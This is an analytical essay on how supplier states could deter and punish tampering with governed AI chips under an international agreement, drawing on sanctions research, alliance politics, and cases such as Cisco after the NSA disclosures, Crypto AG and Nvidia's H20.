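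Recent US policy towards China shows that a government can adjust its controls in small steps. Pham and Scholten note that Washington lifted restrictions on chip-design software in July 2025 and moved sales of the H200, an older Nvidia AI chip, to case-by-case review in January 2026. It also put surcharges on some chip sales instead of blocking them. Pham and Scholten see these changes as a weakness, because controls delay China only if enforcement is consistent. A supplier using graded penalties would need to avoid seeming inconsistent, which it could do by announcing beforehand what evidence would trigger each step and what the violator would have to do to reverse it.

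### Pressure from the violator's own firms

Chip companies in the violator state would have a lot to lose, since neither Nvidia nor TSMC could keep selling advanced chips for long without foreign suppliers. Morelli and Sonno (2017), in *On Economic Interdependence and War*, discuss research suggesting that armed conflict is less likely where the state owns little of the economy, partly because private businesses oppose fighting. Chip firms might similarly press their government not to risk losing those suppliers.

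Manufacturers could object only to tampering they knew about. A government might alter finished chips at a secret site without telling the manufacturer. Tampering at the design stage or in the factory would be harder to hide from the firm, because some of its staff would probably have to help. Those employees could refuse or warn their managers, unless the state could legally compel them to help and keep quiet.

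Supplier firms would also lobby. Nye observes that corporate groups resist penalties that link one issue to another, since they fear reprisals against their own business. Withholding chip inputs to punish cheating on chips links issues less than a tariff on cars would, but ASML would still lose sales and might face retaliation. Bradford and colleagues expect domestic political and commercial pressures to slow escalation in the contest over chips. Such pressure would help if it fell on a government considering tampering, but it could also discourage another government from punishing the violation.

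### If the state expects to lose its supplies anyway

All of these arguments assume that the violator would have kept its supplies if it had complied. This assumption matters because, according to the trade-expectations theory in Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), dependence restrains a state only while it expects trade to continue. If it expects to be cut off, dependence becomes a reason to act before its position gets worse. Nye gives the example of Japan, which attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 after the American embargo led the Japanese to fear that their country would be strangled unless they took a great risk.

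According to Morelli and Sonno's review of his book, Copeland examined 40 cases of conflict between great powers from 1790 to 1991 and judged that economic interdependence was important in 30. His theory fitted almost all of the 30, while the liberal theory that trade prevents war by making it costly fitted only about a tenth. Morelli and Sonno object that selecting cases of conflict biases the sample against the liberal theory, because it leaves out any pairs of states that trade kept from coming into conflict.

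They offer a statistical test that includes pairs of countries that stayed at peace. They define the bilateral dependence of countries i and j as

BD = (imports of i from j + imports of j from i) / (total imports of i + total imports of j),

which runs from 0 to 1. They then estimate how dependence is related to the chance of a militarised dispute four years later. Greater dependence went with fewer disputes in all four versions of the analysis. The result was significant at the 1% level in three versions and at the 5% level in the one with the most control variables.

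This is a reasonable reply to Copeland about trade in general, but it is of little use for judging chokepoints, because the measure counts only the value of trade. Suppose two countries each import $500 billion of goods a year, and their only trade with each other is $5 billion of EUV machines. Their bilateral dependence is 5/1,000, or 0.005, the same as if they traded $5 billion of furniture. Morelli and Sonno also find that the peaceful effect weakens with distance, and the United States is far from Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

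Other work also gives reason for caution. The network analysis in *Microchips and sneakers* suggests that trade's pacifying effect can fade as the weaker state becomes better at exploiting what it gains. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* (2026) defends trade as a source of peace, but even it accepts that dependence creates weaknesses others can exploit.

Pham and Scholten reply that a state that fears being cut off from a complex supply chain cannot secure its supply by conquest. Japan could hope to solve its oil problem in 1941 by conquering oil fields, but no territory contains everything needed to make an advanced chip. But such a state could still build its own suppliers, as China is trying to do, or decide to tamper while it still has good chips to tamper with.

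China is also the hardest state to threaten in this way. It already cannot buy EUV machines and does not expect to, so it would lose nothing if suppliers withheld them. Taiwan and South Korea, which count on continued deliveries, have much more to lose. Pham and Scholten recommend that export controls on China come with expiry dates and clear conditions for removal. In a chip agreement, supplier states could go further and promise access to any member that passed its inspections. A member that cheated would then lose access it could otherwise have relied on. For China, this would mean access to at least some of the equipment it cannot buy today, which would be a large concession from governments that imposed the controls to hold back its chip industry.

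## The argument that allies would never impose the cost

Offering access in return for compliance works only if the suppliers would cut off a member that cheated. This would be hardest for them if the United States cheated, because Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands depend on it for much more than tools and software. A sceptic would expect their governments to decide that those ties matter more than a batch of altered chips, and to do no more than complain in private.

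### Protection and structural power

Military protection is the most obvious reason for restraint. The United States keeps troops in South Korea and Japan and leads NATO, which defends the Netherlands. It has no treaty obligation to defend Taiwan, but Taiwan could probably not hold out for long against a Chinese invasion without American help. A supplier that gave up its American customers might eventually find others, but none of these states has another protector. The British think tank Chatham House argues that committing to one superpower can be the most rational AI strategy for a middle power with acute security threats. It warns that the junior partner then has few options if the superpower's priorities change.

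Washington might not even have to threaten South Korea to deter it from halting HBM exports. A South Korean president considering a halt would wonder how the United States would behave in the next crisis with North Korea. Chanlett-Avery and Lee observe that South Korea has long aligned itself with Washington on security while keeping its essential economic ties with Beijing. Punishing the United States would endanger that security alignment, perhaps over a violation that did South Korea no direct harm.

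The political economist Susan Strange used the term structural power for the power to set the framework in which other states and their firms have to act. In a passage reproduced in Gwynn's *Trade as a Secondary Structure*, she gives it four sources: control over security, over production, over credit, and over knowledge, beliefs and ideas. *Strangely inspired*, a recent case for reviving her framework, stresses that these structures interact. ASML gives the Netherlands a strong position in one part of production, but the United States is strong in all four areas and could answer a lithography cutoff through defence, the dollar or access to AI.

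The United States also sets many of the terms on which its allies cooperate. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) discusses a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August 2026. According to the draft, states that sign the declaration of Pax Silica, the US-led chip alliance, cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The immediate target was a new Chinese AI organisation, but the same wording might cover a group of suppliers planning joint penalties against the United States. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

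### European companies and the Iran sanctions

Europe's experience in 2018 shows how this power can work against allied governments. That May, President Trump withdrew from the agreement under which Iran had limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and he then restored the American sanctions. Farrell and Newman note that many of the penalties applied to foreign companies, including some with no presence in the United States. France's finance minister protested that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet".

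France, Germany and Britain stayed in the agreement and tried to keep trade with Iran going. The EU updated its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with the American sanctions it lists. In January 2019 the three governments also set up INSTEX, a company that would match payments for imports and exports so that no money had to cross the Iranian border.

Most large companies complied with the US sanctions anyway. The French oil company Total gave up its stake in a huge Iranian gas project after explaining that American banks took part in more than 90% of the company's financing. SWIFT, the Belgian payment-messaging system, suspended a number of Iranian banks in November 2018. INSTEX completed a single transaction, for medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023.

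A chip cutoff would be easier to enforce than the blocking statute. European governments were trying to make companies keep trading, and a company can usually find a commercial reason to stop. A Dutch export ban would only require ASML not to ship, and customs officers could check that. But the United States could still pressure ASML directly, for instance by withholding the light sources made in San Diego. ASML would then have a strong reason to lobby the Dutch government to drop the penalty.

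### What suppliers would lose

North American customers provided about three-quarters of TSMC's revenue in 2025, so a complete Taiwanese cutoff would take away most of the revenue of Taiwan's most important company. TSMC could not simply sell the same capacity to China, because US rules restrict what it may make for Chinese customers. Its Arizona factories are also under American jurisdiction.

The loss would be smaller for a state that supplied a cheap but essential input. A Japanese company that stopped selling photoresist to American chip factories would lose little revenue compared with the value of the chips those factories could no longer make. This makes Japan a more plausible punisher than Taiwan on commercial grounds alone, although Japan would still have to worry about its defence.

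Suppliers could also lose access to American AI. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the US government blocked foreign access to them. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). According to Brookings, Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. The order was meant for security and also disrupted American users, but it showed allied governments how quickly they could lose a leading model.

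Brookings expects that Washington might retaliate even if middle powers only pooled their AI resources. It might attach licence conditions to advanced processors, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, or use security relationships to discourage states from taking part. Cutting off American chipmakers would presumably provoke a harsher response.

Japan and South Korea are exposed to such measures. Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. The Diplomat (2025) described South Korea as relying heavily on foreign cloud companies and lacking globally competitive models of its own. The gap in models has narrowed since then. Epoch AI added four Korean models from the first half of 2026 to its list of notable models, though Brookings still ranks Korean models below the best American and Chinese ones.

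Washington could take only so much away from an ally. Chinese companies publish near-frontier models that anyone can download, so an ally that lost access to American models would be set back but would still have capable AI. A threat to withhold new Nvidia chips from Taiwan or South Korea would also have limited force, because Nvidia could not make many chips without those countries.

### When two suppliers must both act

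Even if each supplier could bear these costs, it might prefer that another did. For some inputs, one government's cutoff achieves little unless another joins it. For example, if the Netherlands stopped sales of DUV immersion machines to American chip factories but Japan did not, the factories could buy them from Nikon.

A small game with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose an effective penalty is worth 10 each to the Dutch and Japanese governments, because it would restore the agreement and discourage further cheating. A government that acts loses 4 through reduced sales and American retaliation. The penalty works only if both governments act. The table gives the Dutch result first and the Japanese result second.

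| | Japan acts | Japan waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Netherlands acts** | 6, 6 | −4, 0 |
| **Netherlands waits** | 0, −4 | 0, 0 |

If both act, each gains 10 − 4 = 6. If the Netherlands acts alone, it loses 4. If it thinks Japan will act with probability *p*, it expects 10*p* − 4 from acting and 0 from waiting, so it should act only if *p* is above 0.4.

The game has two stable outcomes, one in which both governments act and one in which both wait. They could want the same thing and still do nothing because neither trusts the other to act. Retaliation increases the trust they need. If it raises the harm a government suffers by acting from 4 to 8, each must be at least 80% confident that the other will act. If the harm exceeds 10, neither should act even if it is certain that the other will. The United States would need to deter only one of them. If it made the harm unbearable for Japan, the Netherlands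 would have no reason to act alone.

Japan is also tempted to free-ride, because Nikon can win sales from ASML if Japan waits while the Netherlands acts. Suppose those sales are worth 7 to Japan. Japan then does better by waiting (7) than by joining in (6), and if the Netherlands faces the same temptation, both will wait.

Free-riding is also a problem when either government could make the penalty work alone, perhaps by withholding different inputs. A government that acts would still gain a net 6, but one that waits while the other acts would gain 10. If the two cannot coordinate, then in the symmetric equilibrium each waits with a probability equal to the cost divided by the benefit. At a cost of 4, each waits with probability 0.4, and the chance that neither acts is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. At a cost of 8, that chance is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

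### What sanctions research says about allies

In *The Sanctions Paradox*, Drezner (1999) argues that states are more willing to sanction adversaries than allies, but get more concessions from allies when they do sanction them. A state that expects future conflicts with the other side worries about relative gains and reputation, so it is more willing to impose sanctions even at a high cost to itself. The target has the same worries and resists, because conceding now would weaken it in the next dispute. Allies expect fewer disputes, so an allied target gives more weight to the immediate costs and is more likely to concede.

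Drezner opens with the sanctions on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. They cost Iraq about half its pre-war national product, but it did not withdraw until a US-led coalition used force. His second case is from 1991, when the United States delayed and then refused $10 billion in loan guarantees to Israel, demanding a freeze on new settlements in the occupied territories. The Israeli government lost the 1992 election, partly because of the dispute, and its successor agreed to a freeze.

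With the loan guarantees, a protector pressed a state it protected, whereas a chip agreement would need protected states to press their protector. Drezner expects a state to coerce an ally only if the ally would suffer significantly and its own costs would be small. Where the gap in costs is small, he predicts no attempt. That seems to describe a broad Taiwanese or Dutch cutoff of the United States, since both sides would lose heavily. A Japanese cutoff limited to photoresist might meet his conditions if Japan could avoid retaliation.

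It is uncertain whether allies concede more. Drezner's *Statistical tests* (1999), a chapter of the same book, relies on a database whose compilers admitted they had probably missed many sanctions between second- and third-rank powers. They had also overlooked some that major powers imposed in relative secrecy. Both omissions matter here because most chip suppliers are not great powers and allies may prefer to press each other quietly.

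Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013) suspected that earlier studies disagreed about the effect of alliances because they included different variables. In *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, they ran a regression for every combination of 18 possible influences on success, 262,143 in all. They used newer data on 888 cases from 1971 to 2000, including threats that never led to sanctions. An alliance between the two states had no systematic effect on success, and neither did their relative power. Only severe costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution reliably helped both threats and imposed sanctions succeed.

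A later review gives Drezner more support. Demena and van Bergeijk (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions*, combined 334 estimates from 37 studies, 24 of which covered relations before the sanctions. They found that sanctions work better between states with good prior relations. However, they found signs that the published literature exaggerates the effects they studied, and studies with larger samples reported a weaker effect of good relations.

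These results are mildly encouraging for a weaker ally that has already made a serious threat. A cutoff of irreplaceable inputs under an international agreement would have both features that Bapat and colleagues found most reliable. But their data include only cases that began with a threat, so they cannot show how often a government considered sanctioning its protector and decided to say nothing.

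Mertens, in *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power*, addresses the problem more directly by studying states that threatened or sanctioned targets with larger economies. The data contain 494 such episodes from 1945 to 2005, and the United States was the target in 161 of them. So weaker states do threaten or sanction the United States fairly often. But weaker states are less likely than stronger ones to carry out their threats, and more likely to face sanctions in return.

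Mertens estimates that a sender whose economy is more than 100 times as large as the target's has about a 1% risk of countersanctions within a year. For a sender less than a third of the target's size, the risk is about 12%. With the support of an international organisation, the risks are 1.3% and 1.7% respectively, so the disadvantage of being weaker almost disappears. Even 12% is not high, but the Dutch risk would be above that because the Dutch economy is less than a twentieth the size of the American one. The estimates also exclude military retaliation, such as a protector's refusal to send weapons, which Taiwan would fear most.

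According to Mertens, organisations can help by making a penalty look legitimate and by helping senders coordinate. The Netherlands and Japan needed that coordination in the game above. In the 1973 oil embargo, Saudi Arabia and other Arab producers coordinated their cuts through an organisation of oil exporters. The United States was already producing oil at full capacity, and it responded with diplomacy and domestic energy measures. Saudi Arabia had security ties with Washington, so the embargo is at least one precedent for a partner withholding something the United States could not quickly replace.

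Legitimacy mattered in 2015, when the World Trade Organization authorised Canada and Mexico to impose over $1 billion in trade sanctions on the United States in a dispute over food labelling. Washington did not retaliate, and Congress repealed the rules for beef and pork. But an organisation can help only if the violator cannot block its decisions. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body since 2019, and it has a veto in the UN Security Council. A chip agreement would need a way to approve penalties without the violator's consent.

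### If American protection becomes less certain

The strongest reply to the sceptics is that an ally has less to lose by defying a protector it no longer trusts. Brookings describes US alliances as increasingly transactional and sees rapidly growing doubt that the US can be trusted. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries, including the Netherlands, that opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland. He withdrew the threat within days, while European governments were discussing countermeasures. *Between Giants* (Kong, 2026) argues that South Korea can keep narrow but meaningful autonomy by adjusting its alliance with Washington and finding additional security partners.

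Russia's relations with its neighbours are a precedent for a dominant state losing leverage by using it. Drezner found that his model explained Russia's coercion of the other former Soviet states in the 1990s quite well. Hillebrand and Bervoets (2013), in *Economic Sanctions and The Sanctions Paradox*, applied the model to the 2000s and found that it predicted less accurately and that Russian sanctions had become considerably less effective. They tentatively suggest that Russia's earlier successes had driven its neighbours to diversify their trade and energy supplies.

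American allies have begun to diversify in AI, but slowly. Noetra has attracted investment from 44 companies and organisations, and in July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven large AI computing centres. The first European centres are unlikely to operate before mid-2028, and Noetra does not expect its main robotics model until around 2030. Neither project would replace American protection or end its users' dependence on American chips.

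Declining trust in Washington does not always reduce what a supplier loses by defying it, either. That loss depends on how much a cutoff would reduce the supplier's chance of getting help in a crisis. Suppose the supplier values that help at 20, on the same invented scale as before. If the chance of help is 90% when it stays loyal and 60% after a cutoff, the expected loss is 0.3 × 20 = 6. If Washington becomes generally unreliable and the chances fall to 50% and 40%, the loss is only 2. But if Washington makes protection depend on obedience, so that the chances are 80% and 20%, the loss rises to 12, which is more than the penalty is worth. A transactional alliance could easily work this way.

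Allies' actions so far suggest that many still prefer to stay close to Washington. The EU joined Pax Silica in late June 2026, although France had initially opposed it and the order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models was only weeks old. Brookings urges middle powers to build more capacity of their own but advises them not to treat their chip inputs as leverage, because that would invite a confrontation.

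## The argument that exposure and lost customers are the real penalty

Even if the supplier states follow that advice and never withhold an input, tampering could still be expensive for the violator if foreign customers stopped trusting its chips and bought others. This middle position requires much less of governments than a cutoff does. The Netherlands would not have to defy its protector or trust Japan to act at the same time. Someone would have to discover the tampering and make it public, and buyers would then act out of self-interest.

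International production should make tampering more likely to be discovered, because foreigners handle the chip at almost every stage. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider the chip supply chain narrow enough to monitor, and they expect whistleblower programmes to help check claims about chip production. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest paying insiders for verified information, as the US securities regulator does. The regulator paid $83 million to three people whose information led to a $415 million settlement with the bank Merrill Lynch. Scher and Thiergart exclude enforcement, and Wasil and colleagues leave it to future research. If the middle position is right, this gap matters less, because the loss of customers would be the punishment.

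### Making chips under a rival's eyes

Besides random sampling and resident inspectors, Aarne and Petrie suggest locking the machines that make guarantee processors to the approved design, so that making anything else would require authorisation from a representative of the international body. They also suggest publishing the oversight procedures and rewarding intelligence agencies for finding ways around them. Secrecy would add little protection, because the most likely attackers are the member states, which would know the procedures anyway.

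Aarne and Petrie propose putting two guarantee processors in each device when rival blocs cannot agree on one trusted design. Both processors would follow the same specification, but each bloc would design and make one. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A weakness that one bloc had hidden in its own processor would be useless unless the other processor shared it. Both blocs would still need to protect the part that compares the outputs, perhaps with two nested enclosures, one made by each. Aarne and Petrie think an increase in security overhead from, say, 5% to 10% would be bearable.

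Another option is for each bloc to build the enclosures that guard the chips the other uses. Each would have a strong reason to build enclosures the other could not open. Aarne and Petrie would not extend this swap to guarantee processors, because a deliberate flaw in those processors could let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

Duplicate processors work mainly by removing the gain from tampering, which may be more dependable than punishing it afterwards. However, a bloc that could make its own processor give wrong answers on command could use the matching rule to shut down its rival's devices.

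Duplication would also make each bloc depend on the other for parts, so neither could make a complete governed chip alone if the agreement broke down. The violator could still make ungoverned chips for its own use, so it would lose only the foreign customers who insisted on approved ones. The harm would depend on the buyers. Nobody has yet sold governed chips, but makers of other exported technology have had customers learn or suspect that a government had altered it.

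### Cisco after the 2014 disclosure

In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). They showed that the NSA had intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign customers and altered it before delivery. One photograph showed a box from the American company Cisco. The documents did not show that Cisco had taken part, and its chief executive, John Chambers, wrote to President Obama to ask for limits on such surveillance.

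China reacted most visibly. According to a Reuters analysis in Fortune's *China drops Apple, Cisco & Intel for state purchases* (2015), Cisco had 60 products on a central government purchasing list in 2012 and none by late 2014. The number of approved foreign brands fell by a third, while the list grew by more than 2,000 products, almost all from Chinese makers. But the list covered only regular spending by central ministries, not purchases by local governments, state-owned companies or the army. Cisco said it could still sell to Chinese government bodies, according to Fortune's *Why China Is Making Life Miserable for Big U.S. Tech* (2015).

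Cisco's order figures give a better idea of the cost. They come from Wolf Street's *NSA Spying Crushes US Tech Companies in Emerging Markets* (2013), Trefis' *Cisco Beats Estimates On Strong New Product Sales In Developed Markets* (2014), Cisco's *Q1 2015 Earnings Call Transcript* (2014) and Vanian's *Cisco Feels the Pain of a Weakened China Economy* (2015). Each figure is the change from the same quarter a year earlier.

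| Quarter ending | Orders from China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | −18% | India −18%, Mexico −18%, Brazil −25%, Russia −30% |
| July 2014 (includes the disclosure) | −23% | Asia-Pacific region −7% |
| October 2014 | −33% | India +6%, Germany +6%, United Kingdom +20% |
| October 2015 | +40% | Cisco's total revenue +4% |

Chinese orders fell 18% between the quarter to October 2012 and the same quarter a year later, before anyone had reported the interceptions. They dropped to about 45% below their 2012 level in 2014, then recovered to about 23% below it in 2015. So within 18 months of the disclosure, orders were back to roughly 94% of their level in the autumn before it.

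It is hard to say how much of the 2014 fall the disclosure caused. Snowden's first leaks, in June 2013, had already exposed much of the NSA's surveillance, so some of the damage had probably happened before the interceptions became known. Cisco's finance chief said in November 2013 that the political backlash had hurt most in China but was hard to separate from economic trends, according to Alphr's *Cisco expects 10% sales dive over US spying*. In early 2014, eWeek's *Cisco Continues to Struggle in Emerging Markets* noted other problems, including customers who were waiting for new products and weak spending by telecom companies.

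Orders from India and China fell equally in late 2013, but a year later orders from India were growing while China's decline had deepened. That suggests a cause specific to China, though not necessarily the interceptions. The United States indicted the five Chinese army officers for hacking less than a week after Greenwald published the documents. China also wanted to build up its own technology companies. One Western executive told Reuters the security concerns were a pretext for doing so, while Tu Xinquan, a trade scholar in Beijing, said the worry among China's top leaders was real.

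Even if the disclosure caused the whole fall, Cisco could absorb it. China accounted for about 4% of its business, according to Vanian. Losing a third of that for a full year would cost Cisco about $600 million, or 1.3% of its $47.1 billion revenue in the 2014 financial year (Cisco 2014). Total revenue fell 3% that year, but in the quarter to January 2015 it was 7% higher than a year earlier (Cisco 2015).

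To regain Chinese customers, Cisco also promised in 2015 to invest $10 billion in China and formed a partnership with Inspur, a Chinese server maker. Cisco (2014) had warned investors in its annual report that news of US intelligence methods could reduce foreign demand, and Cisco (2015) repeated the warning.

American allies seem to have kept buying. German orders rose in the quarter to October 2014, a year after Germans learned that the United States had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. This is discouraging for a chip agreement, because allies would be among the main foreign customers for American AI chips.

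### Crypto AG and the ally that took part

From 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. They had it sell weakened machines to most of its customers so they could read those customers' messages. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the ownership in February 2020, drawing on internal histories from both agencies. The Daily Herald also ran the Post's account, as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*.

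Customers had reasons for suspicion long before that. In 1982 Argentina suspected that its machines had compromised its communications during the Falklands War, but a company expert reassured its officials and it kept buying. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, who knew nothing of the scheme, and held him for nine months. After he returned, he voiced his suspicions in the Swiss media, and at least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, including Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia. Iran resumed buying almost at once, although it had the most reason to stay away.

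By the mid-1990s Crypto AG was no longer profitable and needed US government money to survive. The publicity probably contributed, but the company had already lost money in several years of the 1980s, and encryption was moving from special machines to ordinary software. The CIA stayed until 2018, when the owners sold off what remained for an estimated $50–70 million. More than a dozen countries were still using the company's products in 2020.

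The original company no longer existed when the full story came out, so the commercial damage fell on Crypto International, a Swedish-owned firm that had bought its brand and foreign business. Crypto International announced it would lay off 83 of its 85 Swiss staff. It blamed the Swiss government, which had stopped its exports, and said foreign governments, including some in the EU, were still placing orders. The firm had an obvious interest in saying so, but Swissinfo's *Crypto International blames Swiss government for imminent demise* also describes the export ban as the immediate obstacle.

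The dates partly support the firm's account. The Swiss Federal Council's *Fall Crypto AG* (2021) records that Switzerland withdrew the firm's general export licence in December 2019, two months before the press reports, and suspended decisions on individual shipments in June 2020. The government later told officials to process the suspended applications, according to Swissinfo's *Government calls for swift decision on Crypto export licences*.

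Other governments did very little. The Swiss Federal Council reported hardly any reaction from foreign states towards Switzerland and no harm to the country's credibility. But the Council was judging its own government's reputation, and the revelations embarrassed Washington and Berlin more. Still, one of the few diplomatic quarrels was over the export ban. Schneier reported in *Swiss-Swedish Diplomatic Row Over Crypto AG* that Sweden's foreign minister cancelled a meeting with her Swiss counterpart because of the ban.

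The allies' conduct is a more serious problem for the middle position, which depends on foreigners objecting to tampering when they see it. Several European intelligence services knew or guessed what was happening at Crypto AG and kept quiet. France tried to buy the company jointly with West Germany. Sweden's intelligence service recommended the mathematician who helped to disguise the weaknesses. The Swiss Parliament's Control Delegation reports in *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) that Swiss intelligence learned in 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company. Swiss intelligence later used the weakened machines to gather information itself.

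Some of the company's own engineers also became suspicious. One quietly repaired the machines that Syria was using and lost his job. A whistleblower scheme would rely on insiders like these, yet the full story took 50 years to emerge. A state that tampered with AI chips might need only a year or two of secrecy to gain from it.

An allied engineer or inspector in a chip factory may therefore be a weak safeguard. An inspector from a rival bloc would have much more reason to report what they saw, which supports Aarne and Petrie's proposal to station people from each major bloc at the factories. They say their duplicate processors would work best with two blocs whose members trust one another. That trust may be misplaced, since Crypto AG's targets included the NATO members Spain, Greece, Turkey and Italy. Duplication would still protect Italy from a weakness hidden by the United States if the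 rival bloc's processor was sound. It would fail if the two blocs colluded against everyone else, which seems less likely than collusion between allies.

The history does contain one clear example of fear of exposure acting as a deterrent. After the salesman's arrest, German officials feared that disclosure would cause outrage in Europe and heavy political and economic damage, and Germany left the operation in 1993. The United States, which was less worried, bought the German share for $17 million and continued for another 25 years. So the prospect of exposure might not stop the United States from tampering, but it might make accomplices harder to find. That could matter if tampering required help inside a Taiwanese factory, since Taiwan depends heavily on its customers' trust.

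### An accusation without proof: Nvidia's H20

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors, or hidden means of access and control, in the H20. Nvidia had designed this less powerful AI chip for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator published no evidence of a back door, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any. But the regulator pointed out that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions, which is the idea behind the Chip Security Act.

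Chinese authorities then reportedly discouraged companies from buying the H20. Nvidia's sales of the chip fell about 99%, from $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter to October. Most of this fall was not due to the accusation, because the US government had already halted sales in April by requiring licences, and Nvidia sold no H20s to customers in China in the following quarter. US officials did not agree to let sales resume until about two weeks before the summons.

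At most, then, the accusation explains why sales did not recover once the United States allowed them. China also wanted its companies to buy domestic chips, and Nvidia blamed geopolitical problems and growing competition in China. The H20 was soon out of date, so it is hard to tell how long the distrust lasted. By January 2026 the United States was prepared to consider sales of the more powerful H200. Customers elsewhere did not follow China's example, and Nvidia's total revenue in the quarter to October 2025 was a record $57 billion.

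Across these three cases, the loss of customers had little to do with the strength of the evidence. Foreign governments barely reacted to the Crypto AG scheme in 2020, even though the agencies' own histories documented it. The H20 allegation came without proof, but sales hardly recovered after Washington agreed to allow them again. This matters because a penalty deters cheating only if cheats suffer more than honest states. Suppose a violator would lose 10 units of sales if exposed, but an honest state would lose 8 because a rival would accuse it anyway. Cheating then adds only 2 units to the state's expected loss.

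Governed chips might make this worse. Their purpose is to report on or limit their owners, which is close to what China said it feared from the H20. Buyers would need a way to tell the functions all the states had agreed on from secret additions. Joint design and testing by rival blocs could help, since an accuser's own engineers would have taken part.

### Buyers with nowhere else to go

Even buyers who were sure of the tampering might keep buying American AI chips, because nothing else performs as well. China's treatment of Cisco shows that a government can accept worse equipment if it has other reasons to switch. Fortune reported that the head of Beijing Wondersoft, a Chinese security company, admitted to Reuters that China was still far behind in information security and might need "10 or more years" to catch up. But China already had Huawei, the world's largest maker of network equipment,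 while few countries have an AI chip industry to fall back on.

A German cloud company that no longer trusted Nvidia could buy from AMD or Google, but the US government has authority over those companies too. Chinese chips would be the main alternative, but China's chipmakers are far smaller than TSMC, and the buyer would have to trust Beijing instead of Washington. For similar reasons, customers would struggle to replace TSMC if Taiwan were the violator. A supplier's cutoff would be effective because substitutes are lacking, but that same lack protects a violator from losing its customers.

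Shortages further protect a violator because other customers can buy the chips that distrustful ones refuse. If foreign customers buy 40% of a violator's AI chips and a quarter of them leave, the violator initially loses 10% of its sales. If other customers buy four-fifths of those chips, the lasting loss is only 2%. For a company with Nvidia's revenue in late 2025, that would be a little over $1 billion a quarter, a substantial sum but probably not enough to make a government give up a decisive lead in AI.

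The loss would also fall on the company and its shareholders, while the government would get the benefit of the tampering. Cisco lost sales over an NSA operation in which it had no known part. Washington used public money to keep Crypto AG in business as its customers left, but it could not easily do the same for Nvidia if sales collapsed. Because of its size, Nvidia would also have more influence over policy than Cisco had, provided it knew about the plan in time.

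Customers who cannot leave can still respond by delaying orders, keeping older chips for longer or funding the development of a second supplier. They can also demand concessions, such as more intrusive inspections or the second guarantee processor that Aarne and Petrie describe. A single buyer would be unlikely to get these concessions while others were waiting for the same chips. Governments could set common purchasing rules that excluded any chip without the extra protection, but they would have to act together and withstand American pressure, as they would with a cutoff.

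## How quickly a cutoff would hurt, and how long the dependence will last

A supplier government could impose a cutoff without waiting for customers to lose faith in the violator's chips, but the cutoff would take time to hurt. An AI chip takes months to manufacture, package and install, so the violator could rely for a while on chips already in the pipeline.

Chips already in use would also keep running. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip typically appears 3.9 years after the chip's release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. A violator could therefore do serious work on its newest chips for several years after a cutoff. Under a ruleset agreement, the other states might be able to lock the violator's governed chips, but this might not work against a state that had learned to defeat the guarantee processor.

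### How long each cutoff takes

Taiwan could stop shipping finished chips to the United States, but American data centres would keep gaining capacity for perhaps three to six months as they installed chips already sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold AI chips equivalent to 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were operating if chips take one quarter to go from sale to use, and about 12 million if they take two. The shortage would reach some companies sooner, such as the cloud company CoreWeave, which cut its installation time from about three months to a matter of weeks during 2025. The cutoff would also trap some of the chips already sold, because they would still be in Taiwanese server factories.

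Nvidia would run short much faster. It held $31.6 billion of inventory at the end of July 2026, of which 78% was raw materials and unfinished work, according to *Nvidia's inventory build shifts upstream as memory costs bite* (Hsiao, 2026). That leaves about $7 billion of finished goods. Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2 billion for that quarter and a gross margin of 75%, so the goods it sold cost it about $1.85 billion a week. At that rate, the finished goods would last less than four weeks. The whole inventory would last about 17 weeks, but much of the unfinished work is presumably at TSMC's packaging plants in Taiwan.

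The financial damage would therefore come well before any shortage of computing power. Nvidia's data-centre business brought in $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, or about $8 billion a week, and investors would sell their shares before chip inventories ran out. This might be the quickest way a cutoff could put pressure on Washington, but TSMC would lose its American revenue just as quickly.

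A South Korean cutoff of HBM would take longer to work. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that memory is used 8 to 16 weeks before the finished chip is sold. Chips start operating one or two quarters after sale, so the total delay would be about five to ten months.

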